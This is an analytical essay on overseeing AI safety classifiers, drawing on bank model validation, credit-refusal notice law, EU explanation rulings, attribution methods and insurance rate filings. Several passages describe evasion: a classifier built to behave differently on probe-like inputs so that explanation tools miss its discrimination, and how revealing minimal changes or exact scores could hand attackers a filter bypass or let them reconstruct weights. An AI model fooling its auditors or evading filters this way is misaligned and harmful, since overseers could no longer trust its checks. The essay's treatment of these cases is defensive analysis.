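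A model review can find a weakness and still fail to protect the bank, as happened at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012 the bank adopted a new model of how much one of its investment offices might lose in a day. Its reviewers approved the model even though they had noticed that staff ran it through spreadsheets by hand. The new model roughly halved the reported risk. The office later lost more than $6 billion, and the bank's own investigation found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers where the modeller had intended their average, which understated the risk.

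One disaster can't show how often validation fails, because banks rarely announce the bad models their validators stopped. The documents also helped investigators work out what had gone wrong, which would have been much harder if the approval had only been spoken. A company that kept no file on its weapons filter would be unable to say who had accepted a 5 per cent miss rate.

The 2026 guidance partly answers the complaint by linking the amount of work to materiality and giving banks more freedom in how they organize reviews. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners have usable tools for AI even without new rules. But according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the growing risks from AI have led the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee to urge supervisors to scrap recent policies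 that make it harder to criticize banks. If a reviewer's objections have no consequences, the reviews will soon become paperwork, however flexible the guidance is.

An overseer can check for this by looking at what the reviewers changed. The file for the weapons filter should list every threshold they moved, every release they delayed and every objection that management overruled. An empty list could mean the developers did excellent work or the reviewers had no influence. To find out which, the overseer could give the reviewers a version of the filter with a deliberate flaw, such as a threshold set far too high, and see whether they find it and whether anyone acts on their report.

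## Reasons owed to the person refused, as credit law requires them

Validation helps a bank decide whether to trust a model, but it doesn't explain to rejected applicants why they were refused. US law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s, and the EU's highest court has recently ruled on what companies must tell people about automated credit scores. Someone whose message is blocked by a safety filter is in a similar position, but few laws entitle them to a reason, and a detailed one could help an attacker.

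### The duty in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from 1974, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. In 1976, Congress added a duty to give reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The duty applies when a lender takes adverse action, such as refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The lender must then send an adverse action notice, which either states the specific reasons or explains how to get them. An applicant should hear the lender's decision within 30 days of completing the application.

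Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and to include every principal one. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must mention it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. According to the commentary, lenders don't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

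A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination, because lenders would know they had to explain themselves, and to help applicants correct mistakes or improve their credit. Lenders do not have to publish their models to serve either purpose.

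### Two circulars on algorithms

Lenders that use machine learning may not know why their model refused someone. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal whatever technology they use, so they may not use an algorithm too complex to provide those reasons. It did not accept a lender's failure to understand its own model as a defence. In an endnote, the bureau added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

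The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender cannot simply tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms. If a model refused an applicant because of the applicant's profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that profession mattered because it affected income. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

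Neither circular is in force as of December 2026. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, and they appear on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The bureau explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said it was cutting back enforcement and that nobody's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, notes in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the bureau did not dispute the content of any of the 67 documents it withdrew.

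The duty to give reasons survives because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but none of the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns the notices. The bureau removed the disparate-impact provisions, which had made lenders liable for policies that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted lending programmes designed to help disadvantaged groups. Two organizations sued over these changes in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

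A lender that claimed today that its model was too complex to explain would still have a weak case, since the commentary requires an accurate account of the factors "actually considered or scored" and makes no exception for complicated models. Consumer lawyers can also still use the withdrawn documents in court, and NCLC (2025) explains how. But lenders face less risk from the bureau itself, which announced that it would give low priority to enforcing the withdrawn guidance. The removal of disparate impact may also make notices less useful, because an applicant who learns from a notice that a model relies on something that mostly excludes one group may have less chance of challenging it.

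Some states are going further. Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct it. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also specify when a company may decline a request for human review. Access to the data would help an applicant find an error, but it's no substitute for reasons, because someone who receives 200 accurate entries still doesn't know which of them led to the refusal.

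### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a company makes about a person solely by automated means, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have partly clarified what that phrase means.

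In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender refused a loan to a person who had a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would lack the information needed to explain the score, and the agency would have that information but no duty to explain. If a chatbot company buys its safety classifier from a vendor, a blocked user could likewise be left without an explanation, because the company lacks the information and the vendor has no duty to provide it.

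Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

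The Court also ruled that a company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. National law may not replace that weighing with a rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The European right therefore gives applicants more information about how a model works than the American notice, which only has to name factors. But the American duty also covers decisions made by people, and the lender has to act first, whereas a European applicant has to ask for access.

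### How lenders compute reasons

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors: how much of their available credit they use, how many recent applications they have made, and how old their accounts are. The model measures each factor in standard deviations from the average applicant. The weights are −0.8, −0.5 and +0.6. An applicant with values of +2, +1 and −0.5 scores −2.4, and the lender refuses anyone below 1.2.

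To find the reasons, the lender compares the applicant with somebody else. The contribution of each factor is

weight × (applicant's value − comparison value)

The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to compare a refused applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the second group averages −0.5, 0 and +1.5 on the three factors.

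| Factor | Weight | Applicant | Contribution, compared with all applicants | Contribution, compared with narrowly approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | −0.8 | +2 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| Recent applications | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Account age | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Total | | | −2.4 | −3.7 |

Credit use ranks first under both methods, but the order of the other two factors depends on the method. If the lender gives the applicant two reasons, the second will be recent applications under one method and account age under the other. The lender would then translate the factors into standard phrases, known as reason codes.

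Both answers are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups. The average applicant scores 0 and would also be refused, so the comparison with all applicants explains why this person scored lower than someone else who would be refused. The comparison with narrowly approved applicants is closer to what most people want to know. An auditor checking a lender's notices therefore needs to know the comparison group as well as the weights.

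Neither list shows what would have been enough for the applicant to pass. To pass by reducing credit use alone, this applicant would have to lower it from +2, far above average, to −2.5, far below average. An explanation of the kind the EU Court described could include that figure.

### Shapley values

In a linear model, each factor has the same effect whatever the others are. Many machine learning models don't work like this. Suppose a model subtracts 1 point for high credit use alone, nothing for several recent applications alone, and 3 points for both together. Somebody has to decide how to divide the 3 points between the two factors.

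Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such problems in 1953, as a way to share the gains of a group among its members. Add the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each one makes. If credit use comes first, it subtracts 1 point, and recent applications then subtract 2. If recent applications come first, they subtract nothing, and credit use then subtracts 3. On average, credit use accounts for −2 and recent applications for −1, which add up to −3. With n factors, the general formula for factor i is

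φᵢ = sum over every set S of other factors of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a comparison group. For a linear model, this gives exactly the contributions in the table if the missing values are filled in independently of the known ones. With 20 factors there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the contributions or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the approach popular and introduced a method called SHAP.

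The developer also has to choose how to fill in the missing values. One option is to use values typical of people who resemble the applicant on the known factors. Suppose a model scores only the age of an applicant's accounts, which always rises in step with the applicant's own age. Because the account age can be worked out from the applicant's age, this option gives each age half the credit. A notice based on this result would name the applicant's age, which the lender never scored, and would break the rule in the CFPB's commentary. Filling in each factor independently avoids this, but it means running the model on impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account.

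### Explanations that disagree or mislead

LIME and SHAP explain a decision by altering the input and observing the output, and many of the altered inputs describe people who could not exist. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that discriminated on real records but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. Because the explanation methods ran the classifier mostly on artificial inputs, they largely attributed its decisions to the harmless rule. An overseer who receives only the explanations could miss the discrimination, but one who can run the model on real records, changing only the applicant's race or sex, has a good chance of catching it.

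Even honest developers can get conflicting explanations from different methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data, including credit records. The methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most and sometimes about whether a factor helped or hurt. Most of the 25 data scientists they surveyed had encountered such disagreements in their work and had no principled way to settle them.

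Some of the disagreement would remain even with unlimited computing. In *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024), Huang and Marques-Silva constructed classifiers for which exact Shapley values give more weight to a factor irrelevant to the decision than to a relevant one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a broader result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). For sufficiently flexible models, a large family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than random guessing on questions such as whether a small change in a factor would raise or lower the output. The proof shows that such failures are possible but gives little indication of how often they occur. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

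The results for lending are better. FinRegLab, a research organization, worked with Stanford researchers to test seven companies' explanation tools and some open-source ones on credit models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), they found that some tools could reliably identify factors behind a model's refusals, though no tool was best at everything. Credit models have a modest number of named inputs, which makes the tools much easier to check.

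An accurate reason can also depend on an arbitrary choice of model. When two factors always move together, as some of a probe's activations may, two models can weight them differently and still give each person the same score. If one lender's model uses only one factor and another's uses both, the lenders could refuse the same people and send them different notices, all of them truthful.

### The case for interpretable models

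Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that these difficulties are a reason to replace opaque models with interpretable ones rather than try to explain them. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a model, because if it were, it could replace the model. If an explanation matches the model for 90% of people, the other 10% get a wrong explanation and have no way of knowing it.

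Rudin disputes the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. She argues that for structured data with meaningful factors, such as criminal or credit records, there is often little or no difference. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in US courts. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO to explain a black-box model of loan repayment, her team instead built an interpretable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes.

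Rudin also argues that when many different models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods performed.

Alex John London disagrees with the priority she gives to understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he notes that doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanisms nobody understood, because trials showed that they worked. On this view, a well-tested opaque model is better than a transparent one with worse results. His argument is strongest where trials can measure the outcome that matters, and weaker for a weapons filter, because the operator seldom learns what happened after the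 filter missed a dangerous request.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much information to look at. So an interpretable model may make a reason easier to state without helping a human reviewer catch errors.

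The main obstacle to applying Rudin's proposal to safety controls is the input. A linear probe is as simple as the credit model above, and an auditor can compute exactly how much each input contributes to its score, but nobody could use "activation 2,913 in layer 20" as a reason. Simple rules about words are readable, but an attacker can easily avoid them.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a compromise in which a neural network first scores concepts that people have named, and a simpler model then makes the decision from those scores. A filter could score whether a message asks for quantities, names a controlled chemical or seeks to avoid detection. The lender's method would then produce reasons. But the concept scores would still come from an opaque network, so the filter could give "seeks to avoid detection" as its reason when that isn't true of the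 message. It also isn't known whether such a filter could match the ones companies use now. It seems right for developers to follow Rudin's weaker proposal, which is to build the readable version, test it and report the difference in both error rates.

### What a blocked user could receive

Credit law doesn't cover a chatbot's refusal to answer. The European rules on automated decisions might apply if a company closes an account that somebody's work depends on, but a single blocked message will rarely have a significant enough effect for them to apply. The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant because it requires services that store users' content to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account. The statement must include the rule they relied on and whether they used automation. It is less clear how far this requirement extends to chatbots.

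Even without a legal duty, the user who sent the message has the best claim to a reason, because they are the one harmed by a mistaken refusal. A business that builds its product on somebody else's model also needs a reason. If a pharmacy's chatbot suddenly stops discussing overdoses, the pharmacy has to be able to find out that a safety control caused the change.

Several of the credit rules would improve the messages that blocked users get:

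- "Our safety system flagged this message" is the equivalent of "you failed to achieve a qualifying score", which Regulation B treats as insufficient.
- A company shouldn't name the closest rule if that rule didn't cause the refusal. If only the safety margin of Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers caught a request, telling the user that it had asked for help with an attack would be false. An accurate message would explain that the company also refuses some harmless requests in that area.
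- Where a decision has several stages, the commentary requires reasons from the stage the applicant failed, or from both if both counted. In Anthropic's two-stage system both count, so a reason drawn from the second-stage classifier alone could be incomplete.

The company also needs to find the true reason. A language model that cites a rule may not have relied on it, and a probe's inputs have no names. But the company can delete or replace a phrase and run the control again. If removing the word "ricin" lowers the score below the threshold, the word affected that decision. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this sort of direct test. It can go wrong when the deletion leaves an unnatural sentence, so the company should try several replacements.

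### How much an explanation gives away

| What the user learns | Value to an honest user | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A safety control stopped the answer | Knows that the model didn't simply fail, and can appeal | Very little |
| The policy area, such as biology | Can clarify the request or apply for special access | Some help in choosing what to attack |
| The phrase that made the difference | Can spot a misunderstanding | A phrase to disguise |
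| The smallest change that would have let the message through | An immediate solution | A working bypass |
| The exact score | Almost none | A measure of progress after every attempt |

The fourth row is the explanation that the EU Court thought might satisfy a credit applicant, but it can be the worst one to give for a safety filter. At a threshold of 0.6, the two-input classifier with weights of 1.2 and −0.7 blocks a message that has only the first feature but passes one that has both. An honest answer to "What would have changed the result?" is "Add the second feature", and an attacker could do so without making the request any less dangerous. Credit applicants can game a score too, but much of the advice they receive is to become more creditworthy. A borrower who pays off debts, for example, usually does become a better risk.

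Exact scores reveal even more. For this classifier, the scores for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0.40, 0.69 and 0.25. Reversing the formula gives z values of about −0.4, 0.8 and −1.1, and anyone can then calculate the constant and both weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this technique to copy commercial models in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). An attacker couldn't solve for billions of weights so easily, but could still use the scores to tell which rewordings helped.

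Keeping the reasons secret also harms honest users. In the invented validation file for a weapons filter, about a hundred honest users would see an explanation for every attacker who saw one. Naming the policy area therefore seems worthwhile even for that filter, since attackers who ask about nerve agents already know why they were refused. Revealing the decisive phrase would be worthwhile only if the harm from telling one attacker were less than about a hundred times the benefit to one honest user. That may well be true of a filter for rude language, but it's very unlikely for chemical weapons.

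A company could handle the rest the way the Court handles trade secrets. It would tell the user the policy area and offer a chance to appeal, but show the phrase, the score and the deletion test results only to a reviewer who doesn't answer to the product team. The reviewer could then decide how much more to tell the user. This review is needed because the company could otherwise withhold any embarrassing mistake by calling it a security risk.

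### One decision or the whole control

The reason given for a refusal can be accurate even when the control behind it is bad. For example, 500 chemistry teachers might each receive an accurate notice that a filter blocked their message because it mentioned a toxic compound. None of them could learn from the notice that the filter blocks teachers 20 times as often as other users, or that someone set the threshold too low. To judge the control, an overseer would need the error rates for different groups and the record of who chose the threshold.

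Publishing the whole model would still leave a refused applicant to work out which weights mattered in their case. This is partly why the EU Court did not accept a formula as an explanation.

Collecting the reasons for refusals can help an overseer find patterns. If one phrase accounts for a tenth of all blocks, and reviewers reverse most of those that users appeal, the filter probably treats that phrase wrongly. People who appeal aren't typical of everyone the filter blocks, so reviewers should also examine a random sample of refusals. But even a perfect set of reasons covers only the messages the filter stopped. When it lets a dangerous request through, nobody receives a notice, and the person who benefits has no incentive to complain.

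## Advance approval of opaque models in insurance

In some US states, insurance regulators review a pricing model before an insurer first uses it. These states require prior approval for products such as car and home insurance, which means that an insurer can't charge a new price until the state's insurance department agrees to it. By contrast, credit applicants get reasons only after a model has counted against them, and banks mostly validate their own models.

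### What goes into a filing

State laws generally require that insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate overcharges customers, an inadequate one may leave the insurer unable to pay claims, and an unfairly discriminatory one charges different prices to people with the same risk.

The insurer submits its proposed rates, the rules for applying them and an actuary's explanation through an electronic system that the states share. If a predictive model helped to set the rates, the insurer must justify the model too. Arizona DIFI's *Predictive Modeling Checklist* tells insurers to file a new or modified model separately from the rates that depend on it. Staff at the state's insurance department then review the filing and send the insurer objections, which are questions or complaints it must answer. Some states give the department a limited time to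 respond, often 30 days, and in many of those states a filing counts as approved if the department doesn't act in time.

State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which publishes guidance on what to ask. The NAIC's *Predictive Model White Paper* (2020) mainly covers generalized linear models, the industry's standard type. In a presentation, the NAIC (2021) counts 79 pieces of information that a reviewer might want about such a model.

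For ensembles of decision trees, the NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) sorts reviewers' requests for information into four levels. Level 1 covers what a reviewer needs to begin, such as the data sources, the type of model and how well it fits. Level 2 is necessary for all but the most basic models. Reviewers ask for levels 3 and 4 only when earlier answers leave them with concerns. Level 4 includes the variables the insurer considered and dropped, and access to the people who built the model. According to the NAIC, an insurer should already have more than half of the information in its records, and about a quarter needs deeper analysis.

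One level 1 question is whether anyone looked at the validation data before training was complete. If so, the insurer must explain why.

### From multipliers to thousands of numbers

A linear model for car insurance might use this formula, with invented figures:

log(expected yearly claims) = 6.0 + 0.18 × (young driver) + 0.10 × (powerful car)

Each variable is 1 or 0. A customer with neither feature has expected claims of about $403. Being young multiplies that by 1.20, and having a powerful car multiplies it by 1.11. The reviewer can question each multiplier and look at its p-value, the chance of finding an effect at least this large if the variable had no effect.

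A gradient boosting machine, a common kind of tree ensemble, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the customer and ends in a number. Training adds one tree at a time to correct part of the error that the earlier trees left. With 500 trees and up to four questions in a row, each tree can have 16 end points, so the model may contain 8,000 numbers. None of them is the effect of being young. The reviewer's requests therefore change:

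| What the reviewer wants to know | Linear model | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| What a variable does to the price | Its multiplier | A plot of how predictions change with the variable, and a reason why the pattern makes sense |
| Whether a pattern is only chance | Tests such as p-values, and results on data kept out of training | Mainly results on data kept out of training |
| Whether overlapping variables cause trouble | An important question, because the model tries to use them all at once | Less important, because each split uses one variable |
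| Whether the model is too complex | Whether each variable adds enough to justify keeping it | The number of trees, their depth, how far each tree can correct the last, and the least data allowed at an end point |

The plots can be misleading. Software usually draws them by giving every customer the same value of one variable, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for other values. Suppose a model adds $200 to the price for a powerful car if the driver is young and subtracts $50 if the driver is older. If a fifth of customers are young, the average effect is 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 50, or zero. The plot would be flat, although the variable changes everyone's price. The NAIC also warns that the calculation treats the variable as independent of the others, which it may not be.

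Reviewers can also ask for the details of five to ten sample customers and the model's exact predictions for them. The insurer has to document the method well enough for someone else to reproduce any customer's rate. Reproducing the rate shows that the documentation is complete, though the rate could still be unfair.

### Support without a full explanation

So the insurer can leave the 8,000 numbers unexplained, but it has to show that the predictions resemble actual claims, that the model is stable over time, and that there is a rational explanation for how each variable relates to losses. For example, the NAIC says an insurer would need to explain using murder or theft data to predict wind damage. If the insurer has no explanation, the reviewer may apply more scrutiny, but the appendix calls proof of causation "neither practical nor expected".

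*The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, argued that an earlier draft of the white paper had no basis in law for requiring causal or intuitive explanations. NAMIC has a point, since a variable can predict losses even if nobody finds it intuitive, and a white paper is not a statute. But an insurer that doesn't know why a variable predicts losses will find it hard to judge when the variable might stop predicting them.

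The approval covers one model for one use. If the insurer built the model on national data, the reviewer asks whether it fits the reviewer's state. If another model supplies an input, such as a credit score, the reviewer asks whether the department has already approved that model and whether the version is the same. After approval, changes in the law or later claims can justify another review.

Approving a model may still not be enough. Edin Imsirovic of the credit rating agency AM Best made this point to regulators in August 2026, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). He cited UK AI Security Institute tests on simulated cyberattacks, in which raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by 59 per cent without retraining. An insurer could likewise make an approved model riskier by giving it better tools or wider permissions.

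### Newer rules on insurers' AI

Regulators have since written rules for AI in general, most of which don't require approval in advance. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin that calls for insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems. The bulletin has no authority of its own (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*), so each state decides whether to issue a version. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*).

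To find out what insurers actually do, the NAIC developed an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions about where an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, and what data and high-risk models are involved. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. The NAIC later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, it is a common way to gather evidence, for example during examinations, and not a certification, a rating system or a law. As of August, regulators planned to finish revising it in time to adopt it at their national meeting in November 2026.

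New York's insurance regulator adopted Circular Letter No. 7 on 11 July 2024. It covers the use of AI and external consumer data in pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms). The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) describes a mandatory three-step assessment that insurers must document. First, the insurer checks whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly placed customers. If so, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for the effect. If it finds one, it must still search for a less discriminatory method that meets the same business need. Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the letter as guidance that signals the regulator's enforcement priorities.

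A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating through their use of external consumer data, such as credit history or shopping habits, or algorithms that use it. The state's Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to document how they govern their use of such data and algorithms. It originally applied to life insurers, but InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that the state extended it to car and health insurers from 15 October 2025. Since 1 July 2026, those insurers have had to show evidence of compliance on request.

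The regulation also requires insurers to describe their discrimination tests in an annual report, but Colorado hadn't adopted rules for those tests by June 2026. A bulletin reissued that month waives this part of the report until the state adopts them, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. The law firm Carlton Fields read the original law as making insurers regulate themselves because the state lacked the resources and expertise to regulate them.

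Connecticut may go further. Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, that insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI.

### Colorado's draft test for unfair discrimination

Colorado did publish a draft test for life insurers in September 2023. It never took effect, but it sets definite thresholds. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, an insurer would take these steps:

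1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from their name and location, as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or White.
2. Use a logistic regression to compare each group's approval rate with that of White applicants. The insurer may adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, type of policy and amount of cover.
3. Stop if the p-value is 0.05 or more, or if the gap is less than five percentage points.
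4. Otherwise, find the variables that contribute to the gap. The insurer runs the regression with and without race and compares the weight on each external variable. If a weight differs, the insurer must fix the discrimination.

A parallel test for premiums uses a threshold of 5 per cent above the average for all policies. The table applies the approval test to invented figures, without adjusting for anything:

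| Estimated group | Applicants | Approved | Gap from White applicants | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,000 | 90% | | | |
| Black | 1,000 | 84% | 6 points | Below 0.001 | Further testing |
| Hispanic | 1,000 | 87% | 3 points | 0.006 | Stop |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 50 | 84% | 6 points | 0.17 | Stop |

Asian and Pacific Islander applicants face the same gap as Black applicants, but there are too few of them for the test to detect it. A larger insurer that treated applicants the same way would have to investigate.

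Errors in estimating race can also hide a gap in approval rates. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) warns that the prescribed method has a significant error rate. If a fifth of the people it labels Black were White and were approved at the White rate, the labelled group's approval rate would be 85.2 per cent instead of 84. The gap would then be 4.8 points instead of 6, just small enough to end the test.

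The last step has the opposite fault. Adding race to a regression nearly always changes the other weights slightly, so under a literal reading, almost every external variable would fail at an insurer that reached this step. Traditional factors, such as prescription history, would not fail even if they contributed more to the gap.

A five-point threshold would be useless for most safety filters. If a filter refused 0.1 per cent of harmless messages in English and 2 per cent in Swahili, Swahili speakers would face 20 times as many false refusals, but the gap would be only 1.9 points. A limit on the ratio between the two rates would catch this. A developer can test for such differences more easily than an insurer can, because it can write harmless test messages in each language and doesn't have to guess anybody's race.

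### Scarce reviewers and confidential reports

Most states have few staff who can review a complex model, so the NAIC runs a shared review team that states can use free of charge. The NAIC (2025) notes in a draft manual that some states sign up only as a precaution, for example in case their own modelling expert resigns.

Under the draft, the NAIC would ration the team's time by concentrating on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors that operate in at least ten states. Each state could normally request two initial reviews a month, and the team would keep at least four places a month for states with short legal deadlines. The team would reserve two more rounds for the insurer's answers to objections and aim to finish each round within 30 days of receiving the answers. A model that needed both rounds could therefore spend two months with the reviewers, in addition to the initial review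 and the insurer's time to reply. Actual reviews may be faster or slower than these targets.

Guidance has also lagged behind the models. By the end of 2021, the team had reviewed tree ensembles and neural networks without guidance written for them, according to another NAIC presentation (2021). The appendix on trees followed in 2022. The NAIC's *Non-GLM Documentation* (2024) lists no appendix for neural networks, which are the most similar of these models to a safety classifier.

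The team's role is purely technical. It doesn't recommend whether to accept a model, and it doesn't test for disparate impact. The state has to make that decision and do that testing itself. A department without its own experts could receive a thorough report on a model's accuracy while nobody checks whether the model affects groups differently.

The NAIC expects many of the documents in a filing to be confidential or trade secrets, depending on state law, so insurers can keep much of a filing from the public. The NAIC sends its own reports only to regulators, who can share them through a database, and it promises to use its best efforts to resist outside requests for confidential material. A vendor can therefore show its model to a regulator without showing it to competitors. But outsiders can't easily find out how often the reviewers catch a bad model, so they have to take the quality of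 the reviews largely on trust.

### A filing for a safety classifier

The legal standard for insurance rates translates surprisingly well. A classifier would be inadequate if it missed too many attacks, excessive if it refused too many harmless requests, and unfairly discriminatory if those refusals fell mostly on particular groups without good reason. A regulator would still have to put a number on each. The NAIC's four levels could organize the evidence:

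| Level | When the reviewer needs it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the start | Purpose, version of the protected model, sources of the examples and labels, threshold, both error rates with confidence bounds, and number of candidates tested |
| 2 | For all but the simplest controls | Ten sample exchanges with exact scores, error rates by language and subject, red-teaming results, and a comparison with the previous classifier |
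| 3 | If doubts remain | Messages on which the old and new classifiers disagree, software versions, and rules for averaging scores |
| 4 | If the doubts are serious | Training examples, rejected candidates, and interviews with the engineers |

Level 1 should include the number of candidates because a clean test result is weaker evidence if the developer picked the best of twenty. Red-teaming has no real counterpart in the NAIC's appendix, where the checks mainly involve comparing predictions with past claims.

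A linear probe could not meet the demand for a rational explanation of each variable, because the activations it uses as variables have no names. The developer could instead explain the choice of training examples and show that the probe separates harmful from harmless requests on the same subject. This would support the probe's results, much as plots and held-out data support a tree ensemble's, but it would leave more unexplained.

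Choosing who should review the filing is harder. Insurance departments can reject a rate but have no particular expertise in jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute has that expertise, but it tests models and doesn't license them. Expertise and authority could be combined much as they are in the NAIC's arrangement, with one technical team writing reports for whichever authorities can refuse approval. Legislators would first have to create that power. The team's files would also need tighter secrecy than the NAIC's database offers, because they would contain working attacks, which could do more harm if leaked than an insurer's trade secrets.

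### When thirty days is too long

Waiting for approval can do harm, just as waiting for a complete validation can. In the invented example of the weapons filter, a new attack raised the number of missed dangerous exchanges from 0.5 to 5 a day. If the company had a repair that would restore the old rate but had to wait 30 days for permission to use it, the filter would miss about 135 more dangerous exchanges than if the company had used the repair immediately.

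Insurance law already has alternatives to prior approval. In "file and use" states, an insurer can use a rate after filing it, without waiting for a decision, and in "use and file" states it can use the rate first and file within a set period. The regulator can still reject the rate later. Similarly, a company could make an urgent repair to a safety classifier and file it within days, and the regulator could order the company to restore the old version or restrict the service. The company would still need prior approval to release a control for the first time or move it to a new use, when a delay costs the company money but doesn't leave a known attack working.

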